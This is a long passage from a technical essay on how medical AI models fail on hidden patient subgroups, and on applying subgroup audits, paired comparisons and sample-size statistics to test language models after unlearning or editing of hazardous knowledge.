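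Only one of the collections, MIMIC-CXR, records race and insurance. In that collection, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women.

In one collection, the highest rates were instead among men and people over 80. That collection comes from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses under study there, and its test set has just 37 "no finding" images from people over 80.

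The groups in which the models missed more disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models classified these patients as healthy too readily, rather than just being noisier on them. Using a single threshold for all groups can have this effect when one group is ill less often, because a model tends to give that group lower risk scores.

Which group appears worse off depends on the measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients are ill, and the model gives a clean result to 30 of them and to 850 healthy ones. Among 1,000 old patients, 600 are ill, and the model gives a clean result to 90 of them and to 300 healthy ones. The model misses 30% of the ill young patients and 15% of the ill old ones. But only 3% of the young patients' clean results are wrong, compared with 23% of the old patients'. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this kind of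 reversal in their data, where women and younger people did better when measured by the share of clean results that were wrong. The share of ill patients missed is more relevant for software used to decide who sees a doctor first, because it gives an ill patient's chance of being overlooked.

The labels are another weakness. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether the software works equally well for every group. Doctors also underdiagnose some of these groups. If a radiologist overlooked a disease and the model did too, the model's answer counts as correct, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

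The problem has persisted in newer systems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained on images and text. On MIMIC, the model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points.

### Breast cancers behind a sensitivity of 0.73

Digital breast tomosynthesis builds a three-dimensional image of the breast from X-rays. In *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025) tested software that is made by the South Korean company Lunit and is used at 44 sites in 16 countries. They used 163,449 screening exams from Emory's hospitals in the United States, including 1,368 that had led to a cancer diagnosis. The table shows the results overall and for some of the subgroups.

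| Group | Cancers | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,368 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Invasive cancers | 914 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| In-situ cancers | 454 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Exams with a mass | 236 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Exams with calcifications | 627 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Black patients | 653 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| White patients | 619 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

In-situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue, made up a third of the cancers but 56% of those the software missed. It caught 248 of the 454 in-situ cancers. Performance didn't differ significantly by race, ethnicity or age, so a developer who ran only the usual demographic checks would have missed this gap. In the final version of the study, published in *Nature Communications* (2026), Brown-Mulry and colleagues report the same sensitivities for the whole set and for in-situ cancers, and a sensitivity of 0.63 for dense breast tissue.

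Some of these subgroups contain the same patients. In-situ cancers often appear as calcifications, tiny deposits of calcium that tomosynthesis may show poorly, so the scanner could explain part of both low scores. The calcification AUC is also a harder test than the in-situ AUC because it compares cancers only with other exams that contain calcifications.

Unlike in the pneumothorax case, the weak subgroup here is on average the less dangerous one. Missing an in-situ cancer is usually less serious than missing an invasive one, since some in-situ cancers would never spread. A sensitivity of 0.55 may be tolerable if the radiologist knows about it and looks carefully for calcifications, but less so if the radiologist trusts the software because of its AUC of 0.91.

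The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the software based on a study in which its AUC was 0.93 and its sensitivity 0.86. At Emory the AUC was only 0.02 lower, but the sensitivity was 13 points lower. The false alarm rate also fell, from 16% to 7%, which could mean the threshold was effectively stricter on Emory's images, much like the hip-fracture threshold at Stanford.

The headline sensitivity also leaves out the patients whom the software might help most, because it counts only cancers that radiologists detected at screening. Another 105 women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of an exam in which the radiologist saw nothing suspicious. The software flagged 33 of those exams, though some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time.

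### Breakdowns that found little

Other studies have looked for hidden stratification without finding much. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, which appears on the website of the medical AI company Harrison.ai, tested a different pneumothorax model. Its AUC was 0.981 overall, and no subgroup's AUC was lower by 0.05 or more. That margin is generous, because a subgroup could have more than three times the overall 1.9% rate of wrongly ranked pairs and still pass. Even so, the result is far better than an AUC of 0.77, so more thorough training can evidently prevent the worst of the problem.

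Two breast-screening studies from 2026 also found no notable differences between groups, but neither can rule out moderate gaps in its smaller groups. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared software with the first human reader across age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density. The software's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower for women of mixed ethnicity, but the data were compatible with any gap from zero to 16 points. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer.

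The weak subgroups also vary between models. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) studied models that classify small patches of a mammogram. Architectural distortion, where the tissue looks pulled out of shape, raised the risk of a miss even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Lunit's software, however, caught 83% of cancers in exams with this distortion, ten points above its average.

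### When the best model on average does worse

Subgroups also matter when choosing between models. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT article from January, Jarvis (2026) quotes the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the data in a new setting. The underlying research is *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025).

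Earlier studies had found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on new data as well. Salaudeen and colleagues asked whether this holds for every part of the new data. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections and tested them on a fifth. A program then searched the new images for a subset $s$ of a chosen size $S$ that solves

$$\min_{s}\ \operatorname{corr}\!\left(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{new}}^{\,s}\right) \quad \text{with } |s| = S$$

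Across models, performance on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86 with performance on all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 with performance on a subset of 55,000. Models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on that subset.

A model can be more accurate than another overall but less accurate on three quarters of the data. Suppose it is one point less accurate on 77% of the images and ten points more accurate on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy is then $0.77 \times (-1) + 0.23 \times 10 \approx 1.5$ points higher. This is cancellation again, with a large gain on a minority of the images outweighing a small loss on the majority.

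The range from 6 to 75% covers different test sets:

| Test set | What the models had to recognise | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any disease | 75% |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | 50% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumours in tissue slides | 40% |
| VLCS | Everyday objects | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Tumours in tissue slides | 25% |
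| Terra Incognita | Wild animals | 25% |
| PACS | Objects in sketches | 6% |

Ghassemi's statement is stronger than this result supports. At a correlation of −0.3, accuracy on familiar data explains only 9% of the variation in accuracy between models on the subset. Models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be somewhat less accurate on the subset, but the best model on familiar data isn't necessarily the worst on the subset.

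A search for failures tends to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the subsets the search found aren't just collections of hard images. The reported correlations come from models that the search hadn't used, but on the same images, so the experiment doesn't show that the pattern would recur with new patients.

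A doctor would not easily recognise the X-ray subset as a type of patient either. One label for conditions of the lung's lining applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of all the new images. For general-purpose image-and-text models with no extra training on these tasks, the correlations on the chosen subsets stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, since such models may already have been trained on all of the data or none of it.

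### How far the comparison with unlearning and editing goes

Sensitivity and accuracy are both weighted means, so the same arithmetic applies to unlearning and model editing. Rare cases can matter most in both fields. Patients without a drain were a fifth of the pneumothorax cases but the main reason to use the software, just as virology is a small part of MMLU but matters greatly to a public health laboratory. The training objectives are also similar. In unlearning, the retain loss is an average over the retain set, so a rare topic in that set gets little protection.

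Coarse labels are also a problem in both fields. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026), a review of AI for cancer pathology, warns that a label such as "cancer present" can hide failures on rare or aggressive variants. The filtering experiment had a similarly broad target, "viral proteins", and the damage varied greatly between virus families.

The RMU model that broke down at the word "Challenger" was reacting to a surface cue similar to the chest drain. If every test question about the removed topic contains such a word, the model will appear to have forgotten the topic completely. The tester needs questions about the topic that avoid the word, just as the radiologist needed cases of collapsed lung without drains.

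Hospitals can count how often each type of case occurs, but prompts have no comparable known frequencies. A third of the cancers found by screening at Emory were in situ, and next year's share will probably be similar. The overall sensitivity of 0.73 is therefore a reasonable forecast of the share of screen-detected cancers the software would catch there. A company can study its own users' prompts, but the mix will change with the product.

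Some users also choose their prompts to get around the removal of knowledge, whereas fractures don't change in response to a detection model. Someone planning a cyberattack can keep asking until the model describes a technique that wasn't removed. For hazardous knowledge, the score on the best-preserved topic can therefore matter more than any average, even one with the right weights.

Testers of unlearned and edited models can compare the changed model with its original, which gives them a big advantage over clinical auditors. The clinical studies mostly compare one group of patients with another, and some groups are harder for anyone to diagnose. When both versions of a language model answer the same questions, the difficulty of the questions can't explain a drop like Zephyr's in virology. Withheld training usually doesn't allow this comparison.

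Clinical developers want a model to do well for every group, but developers who remove knowledge want it to fail on the targeted topics, so a high score on those topics is the warning sign. Looking for the lowest score, as clinical testers do, would find the topics where removal had worked. That practice suits the knowledge a developer wants to keep, and it suits editing, where everything except the chosen fact and its consequences should stay the same.

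The causes can also differ. A clinical model may do badly on a rare group because it has learned too little about that group, whereas the models in the Enron experiment had memorised the rare phone numbers more strongly than the common ones.

The clinical findings are therefore good evidence that a model can match experts overall and still fail on an important group, so subgroups still need testing when the average is good. They don't show how often unlearning or editing causes such failures, how large the failures are, or which topics they affect. Even within medicine, the weak groups differ between models, so a list of them would be a poor guide to what a language model has lost.

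## How to find the subgroups worth testing

Splitting the test patients by age or race would not have revealed that a pneumothorax model depended on chest drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find subgroups that expose this kind of problem. A tester can list them in advance, read through the model's mistakes, or have a program search the data.

### Listing subgroups in advance

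In schema completion, an expert lists in advance which kinds of cases deserve their own score, and someone then labels each test case accordingly. The training data, which is usually far larger, can keep its coarse labels. For the hip fractures, a radiologist recorded where each bone had broken and how far the pieces had moved.

A developer can't pick the groups that make the model look good, because the list exists before anyone sees the results. A professional body could also publish a standard list so that buyers could compare products.

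A list of subgroups misses any that its author didn't think of. A radiologist listing types of pneumothorax could easily leave out chest drains, because a drain isn't a type of pneumothorax. Lists also go out of date as new treatments and diseases appear. Nobody can label everything, since ten yes-or-no attributes already give 1,024 combinations, most of them empty in a test set of a few hundred cases.

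### Reading the mistakes

In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's wrong answers for something they have in common. That is how a radiologist noticed the missing drains. This method needs no list of subgroups, and the expert labels only the groups that look suspicious. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) add that cases the model got right are useful too, because a feature found in most of the errors means little if most of the correct cases also have it.

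The result depends on what the reader happens to notice, and rare groups are easy to miss. If a condition affects 2 in 1,000 patients, a test set of 400 will contain fewer than one such patient on average, so the reader may see no sign that the model fails on all of them. When the reader does find a group, somebody also has to check its error rate on new cases, as with the deformed hips.

### Searching with a program

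Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried the simplest kind of automated search, k-means clustering, which sorts points into $k$ groups around $k$ centres. Each point was one X-ray, described by the numbers the model computes just before its final prediction. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take all the test images in one class, such as pneumothorax.
2. Cluster them four times, with $k$ set to 2, 3, 4 and 5.
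3. For each $k$, ignore clusters of 100 images or fewer and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the four pairs, keep the one whose centres are farthest apart.

A person then has to work out what distinguishes the two clusters. Here the researchers already knew the difference, so they could check whether the search would have led them to it.

| Feature | Share in high-error cluster | Share in low-error cluster | Share overall |
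|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain, among pneumothorax cases | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Metal hardware, among abnormal limbs (MURA) | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Worn joints, among abnormal limbs (MURA) | 12% | 8% | 43% |

The search worked for the drains, since anyone comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference quickly. But if the two clusters together held all the pneumothorax cases, the high-error cluster held only about 6% of them, and about a quarter of all the cases without a drain. An expert can use a cluster like this to decide what to label, then use the labels to measure the subgroup's real score.

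On MURA, a collection of limb X-rays, the two clusters were nearly identical. A possible reason is in the last column, where worn joints made up 43% of the abnormal cases but at most 12% of either cluster. If these figures describe the same images, most worn joints were in clusters that the procedure discarded, so the rule for choosing the pair may have failed as much as the clustering did.

A newer method did better in a test with a known answer. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) adapted a program called Domino, which describes each image by the tested model's predictions and by features from a separate general-purpose image model. They found the groups in one set of images and measured accuracy in another, so chance errors in the first set couldn't make a group look bad.

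In one test, researchers added two marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and some bright vertical lines, and made both more common in the training images of diseased patients. They then treated the lines as recorded and the tag as unknown. Splitting the images by the lines missed the much larger accuracy gap that the tag caused. The subgroup-finding program had no information about either mark, but it found groups whose accuracy matched that of the hidden groups.

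On real chest X-rays, the program repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. Splitting the images by the 20 recorded attributes produced no group with accuracy that low. On photographs of skin lesions, the program found a group of 738 images with 5% accuracy.

That 5% is less alarming than it looks. The group held 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so a model that called them all malignant would be right 2.3% of the time. Domino groups images partly by the model's prediction, and malignant lesions are rare in this collection, so a cluster of images the model calls malignant would consist mostly of false alarms even if the lesions had nothing else in common. The planted marks are better evidence that the search works.

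The features the program uses also matter. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, object to clustering on a model's internal features, because training makes a network less sensitive to irrelevant variation, so the features may have lost the irregularity that causes the errors. They instead grouped X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail. The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of sick and healthy patients, sometimes nearly twice as much. Other searches should use the same control, since any division into small groups produces some variation. Visible or demographic differences didn't readily explain the groups, which makes them hard for a doctor to act on.

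### When the records are missing

Sometimes the tester knows which groups to check, but the hospital never recorded who belongs to them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, propose a method called CAPRA that estimates the missing attributes, such as age band or image quality, from the image itself. It corrects the estimated probabilities using a small set of patients with complete records, then gives each attribute $k$ a weight:

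$$\alpha_k = \frac{u_k\,\Delta_k}{\sum_b u_b\,\Delta_b}$$

Here $u_k$ measures how reliably the program can estimate the attribute, and $\Delta_k$ is the gap in the model's performance across the attribute's values. An attribute gets a high weight only if both are fairly large. On eye photographs, most of the improvement came when the share of labelled data rose from 2% to 5%.

CAPRA's groups agreed with the real ones for 83% of the eye photographs, compared with 38% for clustering the images alone. On chest X-rays, it did slightly worse than clustering, with 70.5% against 72.2%. Its estimates of the gap between groups were unreliable. They were too high on the eye photographs (19.0 points, when the real gap was 4.9) and too low on skin lesions (10.8 points, when the real gap was 33.4). Testers can therefore use the estimates to choose which attribute to investigate, but they still need real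 records to measure the gap.

The gap was largest between age groups for the eye photographs and between positions on the body for the skin lesions. Li and colleagues conclude that no single list of subgroups will suit every kind of medical image.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues combine expert lists and error review in a procedure that both hospitals and developers can follow. It has five stages:

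- **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the software is for, what it should improve, and which outcomes must never happen.
- **Mapping.** They go through the clinical process, list what could go wrong, and rank the risks.
- **Artifact collection.** They gather test data, descriptions of how people collected it, and earlier evaluations.
- **Testing.** They review errors, score subgroups, and try inputs designed to make the model fail.
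- **Reflection.** They decide whether to keep using the software, restrict it, change it or withdraw it, and plan the next audit.

The ranking uses a risk priority number, which combines how severe a failure would be, how often it might happen, and how easily someone would catch it. The hip-fracture audit scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4, with frequency ranging from at most once in six months (1) to several times a day (4). It left out ease of detection because staff would have struggled to catch most of the errors. The number only helps auditors decide what to examine first, including which groups justify the cost of new labels. Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety.

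Some subgroups can be defined by age, sex and similar details, which are usually in the records already. Experts add groups based on the risk list, such as patients with a chest drain. Reviewing the errors then reveals groups nobody expected, such as patients with deformed hips. All of these results are provisional, and the auditors should confirm them in a large enough sample.

The article is a viewpoint illustrated with examples, so it doesn't show that auditors who follow the procedure catch more failures than those who don't. However, in *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Kale, Hogg and colleagues (2024) use the article's definitions of three kinds of test to decide whether a clinical trial included an error analysis. Any one of the three is enough, so a trial whose only such test was splitting results by age and sex would qualify.

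### Testing the audit itself

An audit can fail without anyone noticing. *KAISEN* examines this with simulated patients, so the researchers know exactly which unfairness they put in. The audit involves dividing patients into groups, measuring the gaps between them, looking for the cause, trying to reduce the gaps, and monitoring for new ones.

The most serious failure was in the search for causes. This stage alters inputs that might stand in for membership of a disadvantaged group and checks whether the model's predictions change. With the right inputs, it identified the cause in all 144 cases. With unrelated inputs, in 48 runs where the model was at fault, it reported no material disparity in 36 and gave faulty labels as the cause in the other 12, with no sign that anything had gone wrong. An auditor should therefore publish the inputs alongside the result.

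Other stages were also unreliable. Recalibrating the model separately for each group improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19. Setting a separate decision threshold for each group narrowed the gap in all 48. In the monitoring stage, all 27 false alarms came from one of three simulated sets of patients and seven of the eight missed changes came from another, so an alarm tuned at one hospital may work badly at another.

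These counts are specific to the simulation and don't predict how often audits fail in real hospitals. Planting a known failure and checking whether the audit catches it would also work for language models.

### Applying the routes to a changed language model

None of these studies runs a full audit of this kind on an unlearned or edited language model, so the combination below is a proposal. Researchers have tried several of its parts.

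**Testers can use a list of subskills fixed before the intervention.** The 13 cyberattack domains in UNCD and the tiers of related questions in SUITE are examples. If no suitable list exists, a program can draft one. *EvalTree* (2025) uses a language model to name the capability that each benchmark question tests, repeatedly clusters those descriptions into smaller groups, and names each group. The tester can then score a model at every branch of the resulting tree. EvalTree is meant to find one model's weaknesses, so scoring the original and changed models on the same tree would be a new use. The tester should freeze the tree before unlearning starts so that the results can't influence how the questions are grouped.

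**Bands of distance from the forget set.** Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, have built and tested this part. They define the ripple effect at distance $x$ from a removed concept $c$ as the average loss on concepts at that distance:

$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c') \;\middle|\; d(c,c') = x\,\right]$$

$U$ is accuracy on questions about concept $c'$, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the original and changed models. A language model first reduces each WMDP biology question to a topic. A search engine then ranks the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles, and the language model writes five multiple-choice questions from each article. This gave 352,961 different questions for measuring $U$, built around 584 topics.

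All eight unlearning methods applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered accuracy most near the target. Accuracy usually recovered with distance from the target, but at a different rate for each method. The models also did much better on questions about the closest topics than on the WMDP questions, which Rinberg and colleagues take as a sign that unlearning suppresses particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge. Easier questions could explain part of this gap. In one check, paid online workers who hadn't seen the relevant facts still answered 46–48% of questions correctly, although the researchers had picked questions that a non-expert might manage.

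The distances are rough. For Agent Orange, the herbicide, the nearest article is about an album of the same name and the seventh is about the colour. The workers could tell a near topic from a far one with 85–97% accuracy, but did no better than chance when both were far away. A few broad bands are therefore more trustworthy than a thousand fine ones. Each band's score is also an average over hundreds of topics, so it can hide the loss of one topic just as an MMLU score can. The bands are most useful for choosing topics to score separately.

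The original and changed models can answer the same large pool of harmless questions. An expert can then read only the questions that the original got right and the changed model got wrong. For the targeted topics, the expert reads the questions that the changed model still answers correctly.

Some of these changes will only reflect near-ties between answers. The tester could estimate how many by adding random noise to the original model, similar in size to the unlearning change, as Anand did for edited models, and reading the changes that result. A topic that stands out only after unlearning is a better lead than one that also stands out after adding noise.

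A program could help by clustering the questions the model stopped answering correctly by subject and wording. For RMU, activations may be a more direct clue, because the harmless questions it damages are likely to be those whose activations move far in the direction it assigns to hazardous text. Sorting questions this way would take little compute, but none of these studies did it.

**Adaptive search, confirmed on fresh items.** The search for knowledge holes showed that a program can find failures that no list contains, but its success rate isn't a failure rate. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a way to draw valid conclusions while still choosing questions along the way. The auditor bets against the claim that every sufficiently large subgroup has an accuracy of at least $q$. After $t$ questions, a stake of 1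 has become

$$E_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{p(Y_k;\, q-\delta)}{p(Y_k;\, q)}$$

where $Y_k$ records whether answer $k$ was right, $p(Y_k; q)$ is the probability of that result if accuracy is $q$, and $\delta$ is how far below $q$ the auditor expects the weak group to be.

Suppose the claimed accuracy is 80%, the auditor expects 50%, and the stake starts at 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, and each right answer multiplies it by $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. If accuracy is 80%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. The stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however the auditor picks the groups or decides when to stop. If half the answers are wrong, 14 questions are enough to reach 20.

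Zhou and colleagues tried more flexible versions of this approach on science questions with simulated failures, and on a system that uses a language model to extract patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. That system's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and an automated auditor learned to focus on the categories with low accuracy without seeing the category labels.

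Passing such an audit proves little if the auditor is weak. In the science experiment, auditors with a fixed plan often passed models that had a planted failure. The guarantee also covers only groups above a chosen size, 5% of the questions in these experiments. Questions about vaccines would be far below 5% of everything people ask a chatbot, so the tester would have to draw from a narrower pool, such as questions about infectious disease.

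### An audit plan for removed biology

Suppose a company has decided to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a public chat assistant. Before the company changes the model, a tester and a biologist agree on eight subgroups to test.

| Subgroup | Should the model still answer? | Reason for testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, including how to store them | Yes | Close to the target, and errors could harm patients |
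| Diagnosis and treatment of common infections | Yes | Nurses and the public often ask about it |
| Introductory virology | Yes | Earlier unlearning badly damaged it |
| Food safety and fermentation | Yes | Everyday microbiology, farther from the target |
| Statistics questions that mention viruses | Yes | Shows whether the model reacts to vocabulary alone |
| Making pathogens spread more easily | No | Central to the hazard |
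| Laboratory methods for altering viruses | No | Vaccine researchers use some of them, so the boundary needs a decision |
| Production of toxins | No | A forget set about viruses could miss it |

For the last three, the tester uses proxy questions like those in WMDP.

A risk priority number, which is severity multiplied by frequency, helps to rank the first five. Wrong advice about vaccines might score 3 for severity and 4 for frequency, giving 12. But toxin production, with a severity of 4 and a frequency of 1, would score only 4, the same as a trivial mistake that happens every day. The targeted topics therefore belong on the separate list of outcomes that must never happen.

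The tester next writes questions for every row and holds out half of them. The original model answers the other half first. If it already does badly on food safety, later tests can't detect much damage there. If it is already guessing about toxins, a low score after unlearning won't show that the unlearning worked.

After unlearning, both models answer the same questions, and the tester scores each row separately. The biologist then reads the lost answers from a wider pool of harmless medical questions. Suppose 14 of 40 lost answers concern infections in pregnancy, a topic that makes up only 5% of the pool. About two would be expected by chance, so infections in pregnancy become a provisional ninth subgroup. Someone who hasn't seen the lost answers writes new questions on the topic, both models answer them, and the tester records whether or not the loss recurs.

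Next, the tester runs the adaptive search twice, with a preset limit on the number of questions. One search is for harmless questions the model now fails, and the other is for targeted questions it still answers, including indirect questions and questions in other languages. The tester groups the results into named topics and checks those topics on fresh questions. Finally, the tester uses the questions set aside at the start to compute the final scores for the original eight rows.

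To test the audit, a colleague could secretly train a copy of the original model to fail on one harmless topic that isn't in the table, such as diseases spread by ticks. The biologist and the search program then examine that copy in the same way. If neither finds that topic, a clean result for the real model is weak evidence that it has lost nothing else.

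## How many test items a subgroup needs

The audit plan above scores eight subgroups separately, and each score then depends on only part of the questions. If a model's accuracy on $n$ questions is $p$, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a test is split into 57 equal parts, the standard error of each part's score is about $\sqrt{57} \approx 7.5$ times that of the whole test's score. An MMLU average near 65% has a standard error of 0.4 points. The standard error is 3.9 points for a score of 55% on the 166 virology questions and 11 points for a score of 60% on 20 vaccine questions. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

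A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. The RMU model failed 48 of 105 harmless prompts (45.7%). The standard error of that rate is 4.9 points, so the interval runs from about 36% to 55%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for language-model tests, but it relies on an approximation that gets worse as the test gets smaller. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

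$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 48 of 105, the Wilson interval is 36.5% to 55.2%, almost the same as the simple formula gives. The choice of formula matters much more near 0% and 100%. Suppose an unlearned model answers none of 20 written questions about toxins correctly. The simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty, even with only 20 questions. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

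All these intervals apply to the wider set of questions from which the test questions came. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls a model's accuracy on that wider set generalized accuracy and its accuracy on the fixed list benchmark accuracy. A developer worried about collateral damage needs generalized accuracy, because nurses will ask questions other than the 166 MMLU questions.

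Official guidance on this is recent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST's draft guidance on running and reporting benchmark tests, which was open for comment until March 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to measure the parts of a capability separately and to use power analysis to check whether a test has enough items. It does not cover interpreting results, which is where most of the problems described below arise.

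### Scoring both models on the same questions

Suppose a tester wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50%. The usual targets are a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If each model answers its own random set of questions, each set needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

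questions. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 388, so about 390 is a fair figure.

When both models answer the same questions, a hard question is usually hard for both, and much of the luck in choosing questions cancels out. This is a paired comparison. With $a$ and $b$ again standing for the shares of answers lost and gained, the number of shared questions needed is

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{a+b} + 0.84\sqrt{(a+b)-(a-b)^2}\,\right]^2}{(a-b)^2}$$

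Medical researchers use this formula to plan comparisons of two screening tools on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. If the model loses 15% of the answers and gains 5%, the formula gives a sample size of 155 questions. A simpler version that Kotawala (2026) uses in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* gives 150.

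The matching significance test is McNemar's test, which ignores every question on which the two models had the same result. If the intervention had no overall effect, each changed result would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With $L$ losses and $G$ gains, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(L-G)^2}{L+G}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 155 questions and the rates above, the tester can expect about 23 losses and 8 gains. The statistic is then $15^2/31 \approx 7.3$, and the p-value is 0.007. A tester who had only the two accuracy scores would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of questions. The p-value would then be 0.085, and the same fall would count as not significant.

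| Answers lost | Answers gained | Net fall | Shared questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2% | 30 points | 28 |
| 10% | 0% | 10 points | 77 |
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | 155 |
| 30% | 20% | 10 points | 391 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 469 |
| 7% | 5% | 2 points | 2,353 |

A collapse like Zephyr's in virology can be detected with about 30 questions, though the formula is rough for so few. Detecting a two-point fall takes thousands. The row with 30% lost and 20% gained shows the case where the two models' answers are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of questions needed. Kotawala compared five open models with each other on four benchmarks and found that pairing cut that number by a median factor of 2.15. An unlearned model probably agrees with its original more than two unrelated models do, so the reduction could be larger.

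If the test already exists, the tester can rearrange the formula to find the smallest fall the test can reliably detect, which is roughly $2.8\sqrt{(a+b)/n}$. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example in which 35 of 200 results differed between two systems, 18 one way and 17 the other. The scores were half a point apart, but the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of 8.3 points or more. For MMLU virology, with 20% of results changing, the limit is 9.7 points.

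When very few results changed, the tester has to choose between versions of McNemar's test. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the common rule of calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly when fewer than 25 results changed. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that this exact version has considerably less power than the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Mid-p is therefore the better default for small subgroups. In the earlier vaccine example, the model went from 12 right answers out of 20 to 6. If it lost six and gained none, even the exact p-value is 0.03. If it lost eight and gained two, the exact p-value is 0.11 and the mid-p value is 0.07, so identical scores can lead to different conclusions.

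Pairing fails if the tester keeps only the questions the original model answered correctly, because that set can show losses but no gains. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a harmless change turns 6% of all its answers from right to wrong and another 6% from wrong to right. Overall accuracy would stay at 60%, but accuracy on the kept questions would fall from 100% to 90%.

Asking each question several times also makes smaller differences detectable when a model's answers vary between runs. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The tester then averages the answers to each question and uses the standard error of the paired differences instead of McNemar's test.

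### Questions that share a source

Five rewordings of one question tell a tester less than five different questions. If questions come in clusters of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, the number of questions needed grows by the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary on mathematics problems made from templates by swapping names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

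The correlation there was about 0.74. If five rewordings of each fact had the same correlation, the design effect would be 3.96, and the subgroup would need 614 questions instead of 155, covering 123 facts. A paired comparison depends on the correlation between changes in the results, which may be lower. But when an intervention erases a fact, all five rewordings are likely to fail together.

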